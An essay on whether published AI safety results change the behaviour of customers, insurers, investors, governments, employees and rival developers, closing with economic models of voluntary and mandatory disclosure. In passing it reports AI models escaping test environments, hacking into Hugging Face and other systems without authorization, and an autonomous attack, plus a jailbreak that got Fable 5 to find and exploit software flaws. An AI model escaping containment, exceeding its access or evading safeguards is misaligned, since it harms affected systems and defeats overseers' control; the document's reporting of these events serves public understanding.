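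Comparing the models' safety is harder. Developers run different tests, and OpenAI warns readers against comparing even its own scores across system cards. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, grades companies on a common scale in its AI Safety Index. In the summer 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies, and the best grade was Anthropic's C+. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) tells technology buyers to use the index as a guide to how well a supplier is governed, because it does not show how a model will behave in a particular use. It also advises them to ask suppliers for current test results, independent testing and an explanation of any change in their safety commitments. This advice is sensible, but it is not evidence that buyers ask for these things or that any supplier has lost a contract over the answers.

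AI developers' disclosures offer some indirect evidence. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on whether they disclose 100 kinds of information. The four that sell mainly to businesses (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) averaged 68 points. The seven that sell to both businesses and consumers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, averaged 30, and the two that sell mainly to consumers averaged about 23. Wan and colleagues suggest that business buyers demand more information because a company that builds a product on a model takes on some of the model's risks.

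That explanation is plausible, but there are others, including differences in how the reports were prepared. Seven companies, including all four business sellers, filled in their own reports, which let them disclose information that was not yet public. The researchers compiled the other six from public sources. This explains only part of the gap, because among the companies that wrote their own reports, the business sellers still averaged 68, compared with 36 for Google, Meta and OpenAI.

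It also matters what the companies disclosed. The gap is widest for the inputs to a model, such as training data and computing power. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's summary page, reports that business sellers earned about five times as many points there as the other companies. Averages of the companies' scores in four categories show how different the picture is for risks and safeguards:

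| Share of available points | Four business sellers | Seven that sell to both | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources of training data | 67% | 14% | 25% | 8% |
| Computing power | 58% | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Risks | 60% | 23% | 60% | 60% |
| Safeguards in the model | 60% | 34% | 80% | 80% |

Anthropic and OpenAI, which are among the seven, disclose as much about risks as the average business seller and more about safeguards. Their totals are low largely because of what they don't disclose, especially about training data and computing power. Wan and colleagues note that copyright lawsuits discourage developers from discussing their data, and that developers may want to keep their computing resources secret from competitors. Business demand could still explain why IBM is so open about its data, since a customer might worry about copyright claims, and IBM's advertising contrasts its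 models with others "trained on pirated data". But those customers would be responding to a risk to themselves.

Scores may depend more on the kind of company than on the kind of customer. Amazon, the largest of the business sellers, scored only 39, slightly less than Google. Anthropic counts as selling to both businesses and consumers because it has a consumer app, yet a 2025 survey cited by Awan and colleagues found that it had overtaken OpenAI among business customers. If business demand were the main cause, Anthropic should have scored well above its 46. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs may instead be using openness to compete with companies whose models are better known. The comparison includes only four business sellers, too few to separate these explanations. The index measures disclosure, so even a clear effect of business demand would be evidence of better reporting, not of safer systems.

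### Fuller model cards and downloads

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) studied 32,111 model cards, the documents that describe models on the sharing site Hugging Face. In October 2022, fewer than half the models on the site had a card, but those models received 90.5% of the downloads. This does not show that cards attract users, because developers may take more trouble over models that are already popular. The cards also contained little about safety. Only 17% had a section on the model's limitations and 15% had one on its evaluation, while 74% described its training.

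To test whether model cards increase downloads, the researchers chose 42 popular models that had no card or a very short one. A Hugging Face employee wrote each of them a card of about 600 words, and the team added the cards in two batches, a week apart. They tracked downloads in the three weeks before and after, and did the same for 92 similar models whose cards they left alone. In the second batch, of 16 models, downloads rose by 29%, with no significant change in the comparison group. In the first batch, of 26 models, they rose by 2.2%, about the same as in the comparison group.

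It is safer to treat the result as mixed, although Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch. Thanksgiving fell within three weeks of both uploads, and it would also have affected the comparison models. Even the 29% rise would not show that users reward safety, because the new cards also covered other topics, such as how to use the model.

More recent evidence, however, suggests that users do not reward safety documentation. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, counted safety-related terms in the documentation of the 500 most-downloaded open models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in these counts. The model's developer mattered much more, and Chae and colleagues conclude that demand does not drive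 this documentation. Counting terms is a crude measure, since documentation can mention biological weapons many times without reporting any tests. All 500 models were also popular, so the study might miss a difference between them and models that few people download. Still, if the people who build software with these models cared strongly about safety documentation, the study should have found some sign of it.

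### Insurers

Insurers look better placed than most customers to use safety results. They can hire specialists to read system cards, they already put a price on risk, and they can refuse to cover a company that will not answer their questions. An insurer might cover the developer or a business that uses its models. In either case, a better safety result could lower the premium, which would give the developer or its customers a direct financial reason to want better results.

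To set that premium, however, an insurer needs to know how test results relate to losses. Car insurers have data from millions of accidents to learn what predicts claims. A frontier model may have a successor within three months, before many claims have come in, and the tests change too. An insurer can still ask about security practices or past incidents, which may predict future claims better than a score on a virology test.

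Insurance also gives outsiders only limited protection. A policy covers the policyholder's own losses and damage that the policyholder is legally responsible for. If a terrorist uses a model to make a weapon, the victims may be unable to prove that the model made the difference, and so that the developer is responsible. Policies also cap payouts, so an insurer with a $100 million limit loses the same amount in a $100 million disaster as in a $100 billion one. It has good reason to reduce the chance of both, but no financial reason to worry more about the larger one, which is the kind of disaster that the most serious safety assessments are about.

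The studies of users and business buyers above don't cover insurers. The most useful evidence would be insurers' application forms, which would show whether they ask for safety results, and the premiums they charge similar companies that use models with different results. If insurers ask only about data breaches and faulty output, they will mostly reward developers for reducing harm to policyholders.

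### Investors

Investors can read the same cards as everyone else, and large ones can probably ask for more information. They care about the developer's future profits, so a bad safety result matters to them if it could lead to lost customers, lawsuits, a delayed release or stricter laws. If none of these is likely, investors can still make money from a dangerous model.

Good reporting can even look bad for business. Wan and colleagues argue that publishing results on a model's abilities helps sell it, while publishing results on its risks could expose the company to lawsuits. Of the 13 companies they studied, 12 published tests of abilities, but only four had tested for risks before release and published the results with the model.

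Economists often measure how investors view a piece of news by looking at the share price on the day it comes out. This method is hard to apply to AI safety results. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was publicly traded when Wan and colleagues compared the companies in 2025. Google's parent company was, but it has so many other businesses that one safety result would barely affect its value. Model cards also usually come out with the model, so any price movement would reflect both the safety news and the news of a better product. Later corrections and findings published separately by outside testers would make cleaner tests.

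The transparency index is a rough check on whether the stock market encourages disclosure. The established public companies other than IBM (Alibaba, Amazon, Google and Meta) scored between 26 and 41, while OpenAI scored 35 and Anthropic 46, so there is no sign that public shareholders made companies more open. Investors may still have some influence, as they perhaps did on the polluters that cut their emissions after poor environmental ratings. But those ratings summarized a company's record in a form that investors could use without knowing chemistry.

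### Danger ratings as advertisements

A bad safety result can attract buyers. Astra's attack on a widely used browser helped earn it the Critical rating for cybersecurity, but the same ability would appeal strongly to a security team that wants to find the flaws in its own software before criminals do. A record score on a virology test is also alarming to a biosecurity expert but attractive to a drug company.

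Pre-mitigation results are especially likely to work as advertisements. If buyers want the ability being tested, the developer has a reason to test it thoroughly and publish a high score. That could improve reporting without giving the developer a reason to make the model less dangerous. Post-mitigation results are less useful for marketing because they mostly show what the model will refuse to do.

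A Critical rating also has drawbacks. OpenAI put strict controls on its own use of Astra, and a frightening result may lead governments to intervene. The safeguards may keep ordinary customers from using the ability that attracted them. It is impossible to tell from Astra's sales which effect was larger, because the rating and the model came out together, and a more capable model would probably have sold well anyway. An experiment like Zou's could separate the effect of the rating from that of the model by offering business buyers models with the same price and performance but different danger ratings.

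The evidence is clearer that restrictions can drive buyers away. Content filtering was one of the two most common frustrations among the users Awan and colleagues surveyed, and Grok's content policy attracted users. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports that by June the Defense Department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude in its classified systems, because Anthropic would not drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic was losing a very large customer over the same refusal that had brought it new subscribers a few months earlier.

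## Do governments, watchdogs, staff and rivals act on published results?

The Defense Department was choosing a supplier, but governments can also restrict a model or pass a law about it. Other people who never buy a model have some power too. A journalist can embarrass its developer, an engineer can quit, and a rival can copy a good safeguard. They make these decisions at different times:

| Reader | Decision they control | When they usually make it |
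|---|---|---|
| Federal officials | Whether to test or restrict a model | Shortly before or after release |
| State legislators | Whether to pass or change a law | Months or years after a finding |
| Journalists and watchdog groups | What to publicize, and whether to file a complaint | Hours to months after publication |
| Outside researchers | What to investigate and recommend | Weeks to months after publication |
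| Developers' employees | Whether to object, report a danger or leave | At any time, including before release |
| Rival developers | How to test, protect and release their own models | While they develop the next one |

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that developers send safety information directly to governments, other developers and independent experts. A government could then ask for more tests or change its rules, and a rival could check its own models for the same danger. A public system card gives these groups some of that information, but usually later and in less detail. Employees and some federal officials often know the results before the card comes out.

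### Evidence for lawmakers

California's SB 53 followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to include a way to shut down their models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, then asked a group of academics for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, came out of that request.

Legislators know little about AI risks because companies hold much of the important information about their models, the science of testing those models is immature, and experts disagree about how likely the worst harms are. To address this evidence dilemma, the report by Bommasani and colleagues recommended "evidence-generating policy", which includes making companies disclose more now so that legislators can write better rules later. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, amended the bill the following month to include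 the report's ideas, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The argument also appeals to some skeptics of regulation. In *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, the free-market Reason Foundation praises the law for basing rules on demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones.

California legislators have acted on gaps in the safety documents that developers publish. The text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), notes that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail, and gives this as a reason to make reporting mandatory. These gaps influenced the law more than any particular test result did, and the law mostly requires better reporting.

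Much of the evidence that SB 53 generates will not be public. Incident reports and summaries of the risks from internal use are exempt from the state's public records law. California's Office of Emergency Services may pass individual incident reports to the legislature, and from January 2027 it must produce an anonymized yearly summary. That summary may contain little, because the law sets a much higher bar for a reportable incident than earlier drafts did, as Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) point out in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*. If a model broke into another company's computers, the developer would probably not have to report it unless the model hurt someone, caused enormous damage, or deceived its developer in a way that increased the risk of catastrophe. Otherwise, legislators would have to learn about the break-in from the news or from the company.

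The disclosures will have worked if they help legislators make a better decision than they could have made without them. Suppose system cards showed that several developers' safeguards let through a sixth of dangerous biology requests, and California then cited those results in setting a minimum standard. That would be good evidence for the argument. So would a decision to drop a rule because the reports showed that a risk was small. A law passed after a newspaper scandal would be weaker evidence, since legislators might have passed it without the disclosures.

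*Trust but Verify* credits SB 53 with inspiring the New York and Illinois laws, but copying a disclosure requirement does not show that governments learn from the disclosures. An early test of that will be whether California's Department of Technology uses them in recommending whether to change the definition of a frontier model, which it must do by January 1, 2027. SB 53's reports will be of limited help, because developers do not have to report on models below the present threshold of computing power. Singer and Phillips-Robins cite the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose models were below the threshold in 2025 although the US government's own tests had found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than similar American models.

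SB 53 does not require the legislature to act on a finding, however bad it is. A developer that expects a strict rule might still improve early to avoid it, as some polluters did before their first pollution figures came out in the 1980s.

### The 2026 restrictions on Claude and GPT-5.6

In February 2026, Anthropic published a "sabotage report" on the risks of AI acting without human intervention. According to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026), the technology and business worlds were obsessed with the subject, but it "hardly registers in the White House and Congress".

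Two months later, in April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser. It decided against a general release. Officials reacted within hours. On April 7, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell privately briefed the heads of five major banks, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports that the officials wanted the banks to know about Mythos and similar models and to protect their systems.

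Unlike the February report, this finding described something specific that a model could already do, and it reached officials responsible for the banks that criminals might attack. In Fung and colleagues' terms, it was embedded information. But publication was only one way it reached them. Reuters' *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks, sources say* (2026) mentions that Anthropic was already in discussions with the government. David Sacks, who co-leads President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, later complained that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to Washington and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon".

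On June 2 Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary process for the government to examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) says that officials had grown more concerned since Anthropic's warning. The order is probably the clearest case of a developer's finding affecting federal policy, though nobody can separate the effect of the public announcement from that of the private meetings.

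On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Three days later the US government ordered it to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no details of the security concern, and the government had supplied its evidence only verbally.

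That evidence concerned a jailbreak that Amazon researchers had used to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the order came after the government learned of Amazon's report. Anthropic then ran the same tasks on other models and found that several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the code.

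If this account is right, officials gave more weight to a finding they received privately than to the assessments done before the launch. The US government had taken part in those assessments, joining the UK AI Security Institute and others in thousands of hours of attempts to defeat Fable 5's safeguards. None of the testers had found a jailbreak that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the order look unreasonable, but Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford who reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, also saw no risk beyond those that other public models already posed.

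In response, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and it blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extremely strong. The government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the remaining controls on June 30.

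A safety finding led a developer to change its safeguards in less than three weeks, but the pressure came from an order that had taken its best product off the market. The change probably didn't make anyone much safer, since an attacker could have used a weaker model to do the same thing. The classifier improved Fable 5's result on one jailbreak but also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

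Before the general release of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI restricted it to about 20 partners approved by the government. OpenAI said on June 26 that the administration had requested this. Chief executive Sam Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to a report in The Information cited by McNeal (2026) in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*. OpenAI said publicly that the model did not cross the company's own risk threshold, though it admitted that there could be unforeseen risks. Officials therefore cannot have relied simply on OpenAI's published conclusion. They may have had confidential test results, or the warning about Mythos may have made them cautious about any model with similar abilities.

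These cases suggest that publication matters least to the most powerful officials, who can test a model before release or call the developer rather than wait for a system card. Publication is more useful to those without that access, such as state legislators, foreign governments, and experts who want to know whether a restriction makes sense.

The government's reasons were harder to find than the developers' results. The Commerce Department did not say how it chose the organizations that could use Mythos 5, according to a report summarized by GovConWire. Senator Mark Warner said the head of the National Security Agency had described Mythos breaking into classified systems during testing. This set off widespread speculation, and a US official later had to explain what the remark referred to. Mark Pincus, an investor in OpenAI and Anthropic, complains in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's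 tech allies* (2026) that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target".

When a government restricts a model without saying why, rival developers learn that officials are worried but not what to fix. If the government published the finding and the standard it applied, every developer could check its own model against them.

A public failure doesn't necessarily deter the government, either. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into parts of Hugging Face. Weeks later it made GPT-5.6 available for government work, even though one of the GPT-5.6 models had been involved in an autonomous attack (Kelley, 2026, *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*).

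### Journalists, watchdogs and researchers

Journalists can bring findings to people who would never open a long report, such as Anthropic's 186-page risk report of August 2026. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) highlighted the report's higher risk rating and the existence of an unreleased model that seemed more powerful than Mythos. It also quoted Anthropic's admission that its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in its models' abilities. The report clearly affected Axios' coverage, but it is much harder to tell whether the coverage affected Anthropic. The company replied that it routinely trains exploratory models it does not intend to release.

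Watchdog groups can use a developer's published promises against it. One, the Midas Project, has already filed a complaint against OpenAI. The policy group ARI objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

Another group, Guidelight AI Standards, graded five developers on their published plans for containing a model that escapes. According to a news digest by ZURB, OpenAI came first with 3 out of 5, mostly because it had paused some work and described the steps it took. Anthropic and Meta scored lowest. Grades like these mainly reward better reporting, because a developer can raise its grade by publishing a better plan even if it is no better prepared.

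Outside researchers sometimes notice problems that don't show in a developer's headline figure. In November 2026 OpenAI published a model card for a system that detects images of child sexual abuse. The system is a safeguard, not a frontier model, and the card broke down its results by race. Its main signal caught about 61% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 85% to 90% for the other groups. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, used these figures to argue that the company should investigate the gap and show progress in closing it.

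Rodriguez and colleagues published their article the same month, so it is too early to expect an improvement. They are hopeful because greater transparency has reduced racial bias in other kinds of image recognition. They also praise OpenAI for revealing the gap, since the other developers of such systems publish no cards and may be doing just as badly. Without the breakdown by race, outsiders would have had nothing specific to ask OpenAI to fix.

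### Employees

Employees can object to a result while the company still has time to change the model. They are also hard to replace, which gives managers a reason to listen.

Employees rarely need a published report to learn about their own company's models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. Many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, because the models had been so hard to contain or control in tests. Some thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted to stop training new models. Several feared executives would choose profit over safety. OpenAI told Mills it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage.

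This is good evidence that bad results worry employees, but not that publishing those results worries them. The employees were reacting to models that the public had not seen and that had no system card.

Employees can still learn from published results what is happening at other companies. A source told Axios (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026) that the Hugging Face incident had started a broader shift in how AI companies think about scaling up safely. People outside OpenAI could follow the incident because it was public. In September, a Fortune (2026) article about an Anthropic researcher's resignation included a similar concern about models "from multiple developers" that had hacked their way out of tests. Neither article shows how much employees would have worried if they had known only about their own company's models.

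Johnson's best explanation for why employers reacted to OSHA's press releases was that they feared their own workers, at least where unions were strong. AI researchers may not need a union to put pressure on their employers if a rival is eager to hire them. When OpenAI paused some work in August, Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom argued that more of its researchers would otherwise have left. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports his comment and lists four recent departures from senior safety and ethics roles, but does not give the reasons for them. Freedman's explanation is plausible, but OpenAI said it paused because of what it had found in its own model.

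Employees' fears could also lead developers to publish less. One proposal in the debates that Mills describes is to use future frontier models only internally. SB 53 would then require developers to give the state a confidential summary of those models' risks, but not to publish a report on them. Anthropic says that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

### Rival developers

A rival has the expertise to understand a system card and can act on it directly, by testing for a newly reported danger or adopting a safeguard that worked. It may not need a public document to do this. Kolt and colleagues suggested a private exchange in which only developers that contribute information receive any, so that none can benefit from others' openness without sharing. Publication, however, also reaches small developers and newcomers that have little to trade.

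Some practices have spread in 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems, and that both paused some tests to add safeguards. One announcement may have prompted the other, since a developer that reads about a rival's incident has good reason to check its own records. But both companies' models were getting better at hacking, so the companies might have had similar incidents and disclosed them anyway.

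Restricted release has a similar history. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners in April. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI initially limited Astra's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers. OpenAI could have been following Anthropic's example, but it had also released GPT-5.6 to selected partners in June at the government's request, and Astra had reached the Critical level under OpenAI's own framework.

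A clearer case of developers working together followed the order against Fable 5, when Anthropic began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it allows, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily others could discover it. A shared scale could make published findings easier to compare, and might have helped officials judge Amazon's report. However, the immediate reason for the work was the dispute with the government.

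Reading a rival's report does not always make a developer more cautious. Anthropic and OpenAI had read each other's public statements but reached different decisions about their own models. On August 14, Anthropic said it would not need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Four days later, OpenAI paused some of its work.

A developer may see a rival's caution as an opportunity. According to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026), when one company refuses something on safety grounds, another is likely to step in, as OpenAI did after Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department. The positions reversed in early September, when Anthropic released new versions of Fable and Mythos while OpenAI was announcing limits on Astra. The new versions addressed customers' complaints, including that the earlier model refused too many requests.

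## Why would a developer publish a bad result, or run the test at all?

Customers, officials and rivals can react only to results they see, so a developer that expects a bad reaction has a reason to withhold them. Economists have studied this problem since around 1980, mostly for ordinary products and company shares. They first argued that a company should never gain by withholding information. Much of the later work explains why companies often do gain, and how a legal duty to publish affects the decision to test.

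### Unraveling

Suppose every developer has tested its model and knows its risk, a number from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. A developer can publish the number or say nothing, but it cannot lie. Readers have to guess a silent developer's risk, and a higher guess is worse for the developer.

A developer with a bad result gains by publishing it if readers would otherwise assume a worse one. Suppose developers' risks are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and only those with a risk below 0.5 publish. Readers who understand this will put the silent ones at 0.75, the average of the rest, so a developer with a risk of 0.6 does better by publishing. Once everyone below 0.75 publishes, readers put the silent ones at 0.875, and developers up to that level publish too. This continues until only a developer with the worst possible result has nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this process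 unraveling.

Two economists published versions of the argument in 1981. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, reasoned that a group of silent sellers cannot last, because the best of them would always want to show that it is better than the group's average. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, described a salesman who can withhold facts about a product but not misstate them, perhaps because the buyer can ask for a demonstration. If communicating costs nothing and the buyer can detect any withholding, the buyer should be extremely skeptical, and the salesman can then do no better than reveal everything. The salesman may also be vague, but a skeptical buyer should treat a vague report as the worst result it could describe. If a developer says only that its model scored below a danger threshold, readers should therefore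 assume that it scored just below.

If frontier AI worked like this, developers would publish bad results without any law, since silence would look even worse. They would also have a reason to make their models safer, because readers would see every reduction in risk.

Even in theory, though, this works only if publishing is almost free. Smith's Stanford lecture slides, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, describe early models that added a fixed cost of disclosure, so that a company publishes only if its result beats readers' guess by more than that cost. In the example, if publishing costs a developer as much as a rise of 0.05 in perceived risk, the riskiest 10% stay silent. If readers cared only a tenth as much about risk, the same cost would keep every developer silent. Developers face such costs, including staff time and the danger of helping rivals or attackers, and many customers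 have little reason to care about harm to outsiders.

### Silence with an innocent explanation

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose disclosure would affect the share price but not the business itself. In Dye's model, as Smith presents it, a manager may have no information and be unable to prove that. Investors cannot tell this manager from one who is hiding bad news, so hiding bad news keeps the share price higher than it would be if investors knew the news.

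The same thing happens if some AI developers have not tested. Let q be the share that have, and let x be the risk that readers assign to a silent developer. A developer that has tested will publish a risk below x and hide a risk above it. The silent group therefore contains:

- developers that have not tested, a share 1 − q of the total, with an average risk of 1/2;
- developers that have tested and are hiding the result, a share q(1 − x), with an average risk of (1 + x)/2.

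If readers reason correctly, x is the average risk of the whole silent group:

x = [(1 − q) × 1/2 + q(1 − x) × (1 + x)/2] / [(1 − q) + q(1 − x)]

This simplifies to qx² − 2x + 1 = 0, and the solution that lies between 0 and 1 is:

x = (1 − √(1 − q)) / q

With q = 0.75, x is 2/3. Out of twelve developers, nine have tested. Six of these publish their results, and three hide a risk above 2/3. The other three have not tested, so half of the six silent developers are hiding a bad result. Readers estimate the risk at 2/3 for each silent developer. That is correct on average, but the untested developers average 1/2 and those hiding a result average 5/6.

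The outcome depends heavily on how many developers have tested:

| Developers that have tested (q) | Readers' estimate for a silent developer (x) | Silent, as a share of all developers | Hiding a result, as a share of silent developers | Hiding a result, as a share of those that tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.51 | 95% | 5% | 49% |
| 50% | 0.59 | 71% | 29% | 41% |
| 75% | 0.67 | 50% | 50% | 33% |
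| 99% | 0.91 | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0% | none | 0% |

When everyone has tested, and readers know it, everyone discloses. Even slight doubt about whether a developer has tested changes this. If 99% have tested, about one in eleven of them can still withhold a bad result, because readers may think they are among the 1% that have not tested. If only 10% have tested, readers put a silent developer at 0.51, hardly worse than the 0.50 they would assign to one they knew had not tested, and nearly half of the developers that test withhold the result.

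### A duty to disclose and the decision to test

A law that makes developers publish whatever they find cannot reveal the result of a test that nobody ran. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) showed that such a law also makes companies less willing to test.

In the example, assume that a developer's payoff falls one for one with the risk that readers perceive, and that 75% of developers have tested. Without a duty to disclose, readers estimate an untested developer's risk at x = 2/3. If the developer runs the test and finds a lower risk, it can publish the result and gain the difference. If it finds a higher risk, it can stay silent and readers will still estimate 2/3, so testing cannot hurt it. The test has a 2/3 chance of helping, by 1/3 on average, so it is worth x²/2 = 2/9, or about 0.22. A developer will run the test if it costs less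 than that.

Now suppose that the law requires developers to publish every result, and that developers comply. Readers know that a developer that publishes nothing has not tested, so they rate it at 1/2. A developer that tests must publish whatever it finds, and the possible results also average 1/2, so it cannot expect testing to raise its rating. If it has to pay for the test, it will not run it, and readers will learn nothing.

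The duty to publish lowers the test's value in two ways. Developers can no longer hide a bad result, which accounts for a quarter of the fall. The other three quarters come from a change in how readers see developers that publish nothing. Without the duty, readers suspect these developers of hiding something, which is part of the reason developers test. The duty removes that suspicion because a developer that publishes nothing must not have tested, so readers treat it as average.

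In Polinsky and Shavell's own model, which is less extreme, a company with a duty to publish still gains from testing, because knowing its product's risk lets it set a better price. It gains less than it would without the duty. Suppose a company would earn $100 million if its product proved harmless and $25 million if it proved very risky, and the two outcomes are equally likely. If nobody knows the risk, buyers assume something in between and the company earns $56 million. If the company tests and publishes, it earns $62.5 million on average, because a good result lets it both charge more and sell more. The test is worth about $6 million to the company even though it cannot hide the result. The dollar figures are invented, but they follow from the straight-line demand curve that Polinsky and Shavell use as an illustration. With that kind of demand, the test is worth twice as much to society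 as to the company, so companies will test too little even in this model.

The duty to publish results could make society better or worse off. With the duty, buyers see all the bad results that companies find. Without it, companies run more tests and publish more good results, which help buyers who would otherwise have avoided a safe product. Polinsky and Shavell found no simple rule for which effect is larger.

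Their comparison leaves out harm to people other than customers and a company's ability to make its product safer after seeing the result, both of which matter a great deal for frontier AI. Testing is worth more to a developer that can fix what it finds, whether or not it must publish the results, and having to publish may give it a reason to make those fixes. The model therefore shows a cost of compulsory disclosure without the main benefit that supporters of disclosure expect.

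Whether liability changes this result depends on the kind of liability. Under strict liability, a company pays for all the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Customers know they will be compensated, so they don't need to know the risk, and a duty to disclose doesn't affect testing. The company still wants to know the risk, because it will pay for any harm. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Companies in the model take exactly the required care, so they never pay. Customers therefore bear the harm, and a duty to disclose still discourages testing.

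Strict liability might therefore keep AI developers testing for data leaks and costly errors. It would do less to encourage testing for the worst risks, because no developer could compensate the victims of a large enough catastrophe, even if the victims could prove that its model was responsible. A written test result can also hurt a company in court by showing that it knew of a danger. Polinsky and Shavell mention lawsuits over the painkiller Vioxx, Ford cars and tobacco in which a company's failure to disclose was an issue. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that might run fewer studies of side effects if it had to publish them all.

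To enforce a duty to disclose, someone must also be able to find out whether a company has a result. Polinsky and Shavell assume that a private auditor could not certify that a company has never tested, but that the state sometimes could, because it can demand documents and question people under oath. The state could also require the tests themselves, but it may not know enough to choose them well. For example, American bicycle makers must test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress makers must test for fire resistance but not toxic smoke.

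### Easy pass marks

A developer that does test may also be able to choose the test. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) studies a seller who does not yet know a product's quality, privately picks a test, and decides whether to publish the result. Any test may fail to produce a usable result, so again, a seller who publishes nothing may have nothing to publish. Buyers learn which test the seller took only if the seller publishes the result.

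Take quality from 0 to 1, where 1 is best and every value is equally likely, and suppose that 75% of tests produce a usable result. The available tests are pass/fail, and they differ only in the pass mark. A seller who passes says so, and one who fails stays silent. If the pass mark is y, readers who know this will put the quality of a seller who passes at (1 + y)/2, and that of a silent seller at:

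(1 + 3y²) / (2 + 6y)

Suppose readers expect a pass mark of 0.58. They estimate a silent seller's quality at 0.37 and a passing seller's at 0.79, and their estimates average 0.50 across all sellers, which is the true average quality. Now one seller secretly switches to an easier test with a pass mark of 1/3. Allowing for tests that produce no usable result, this seller passes half the time, and readers who see the easier pass estimate its quality at 0.67. The rest of the time the seller is silent, and readers, who don't know about the switch, still estimate 0.37. Their estimates of this seller average about 0.52, above the 0.50 average for all sellers, so it gains by switching.

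Other sellers will do the same, and readers will come to expect the easier test. Once they do, they put a silent seller at 0.33. Going easier still would not pay. With a pass mark of 0.2, a seller would pass more often, but readers would assign only 0.60 to a pass, and the average would be 0.49. Sellers therefore settle on 1/3, where the pass mark equals the quality that readers assign to silence. (Setting the formula equal to y gives 3y² + 2y − 1 = 0, and y = 1/3 is the positive solution.)

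DeMarzo and colleagues call the general result the minimum principle. Sellers choose the available test that makes readers think worst of a seller who stays silent. If sellers were using a different test, one of them could switch to this test without readers noticing. That seller could publish any good results and, if it stayed silent, would still be judged as favorably as under the old test. Readers' expectations are stable only when no such switch is available.

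A pass mark of 1/3 is too low to be very informative. A seller with a quality of 0.4 passes, so readers estimate its quality at 0.67, although 0.4 is much closer to 0.33, their estimate for silent sellers. The most informative pass mark is halfway between the estimates it produces for silence and for a pass, which in this example is 1/√3, or about 0.58.

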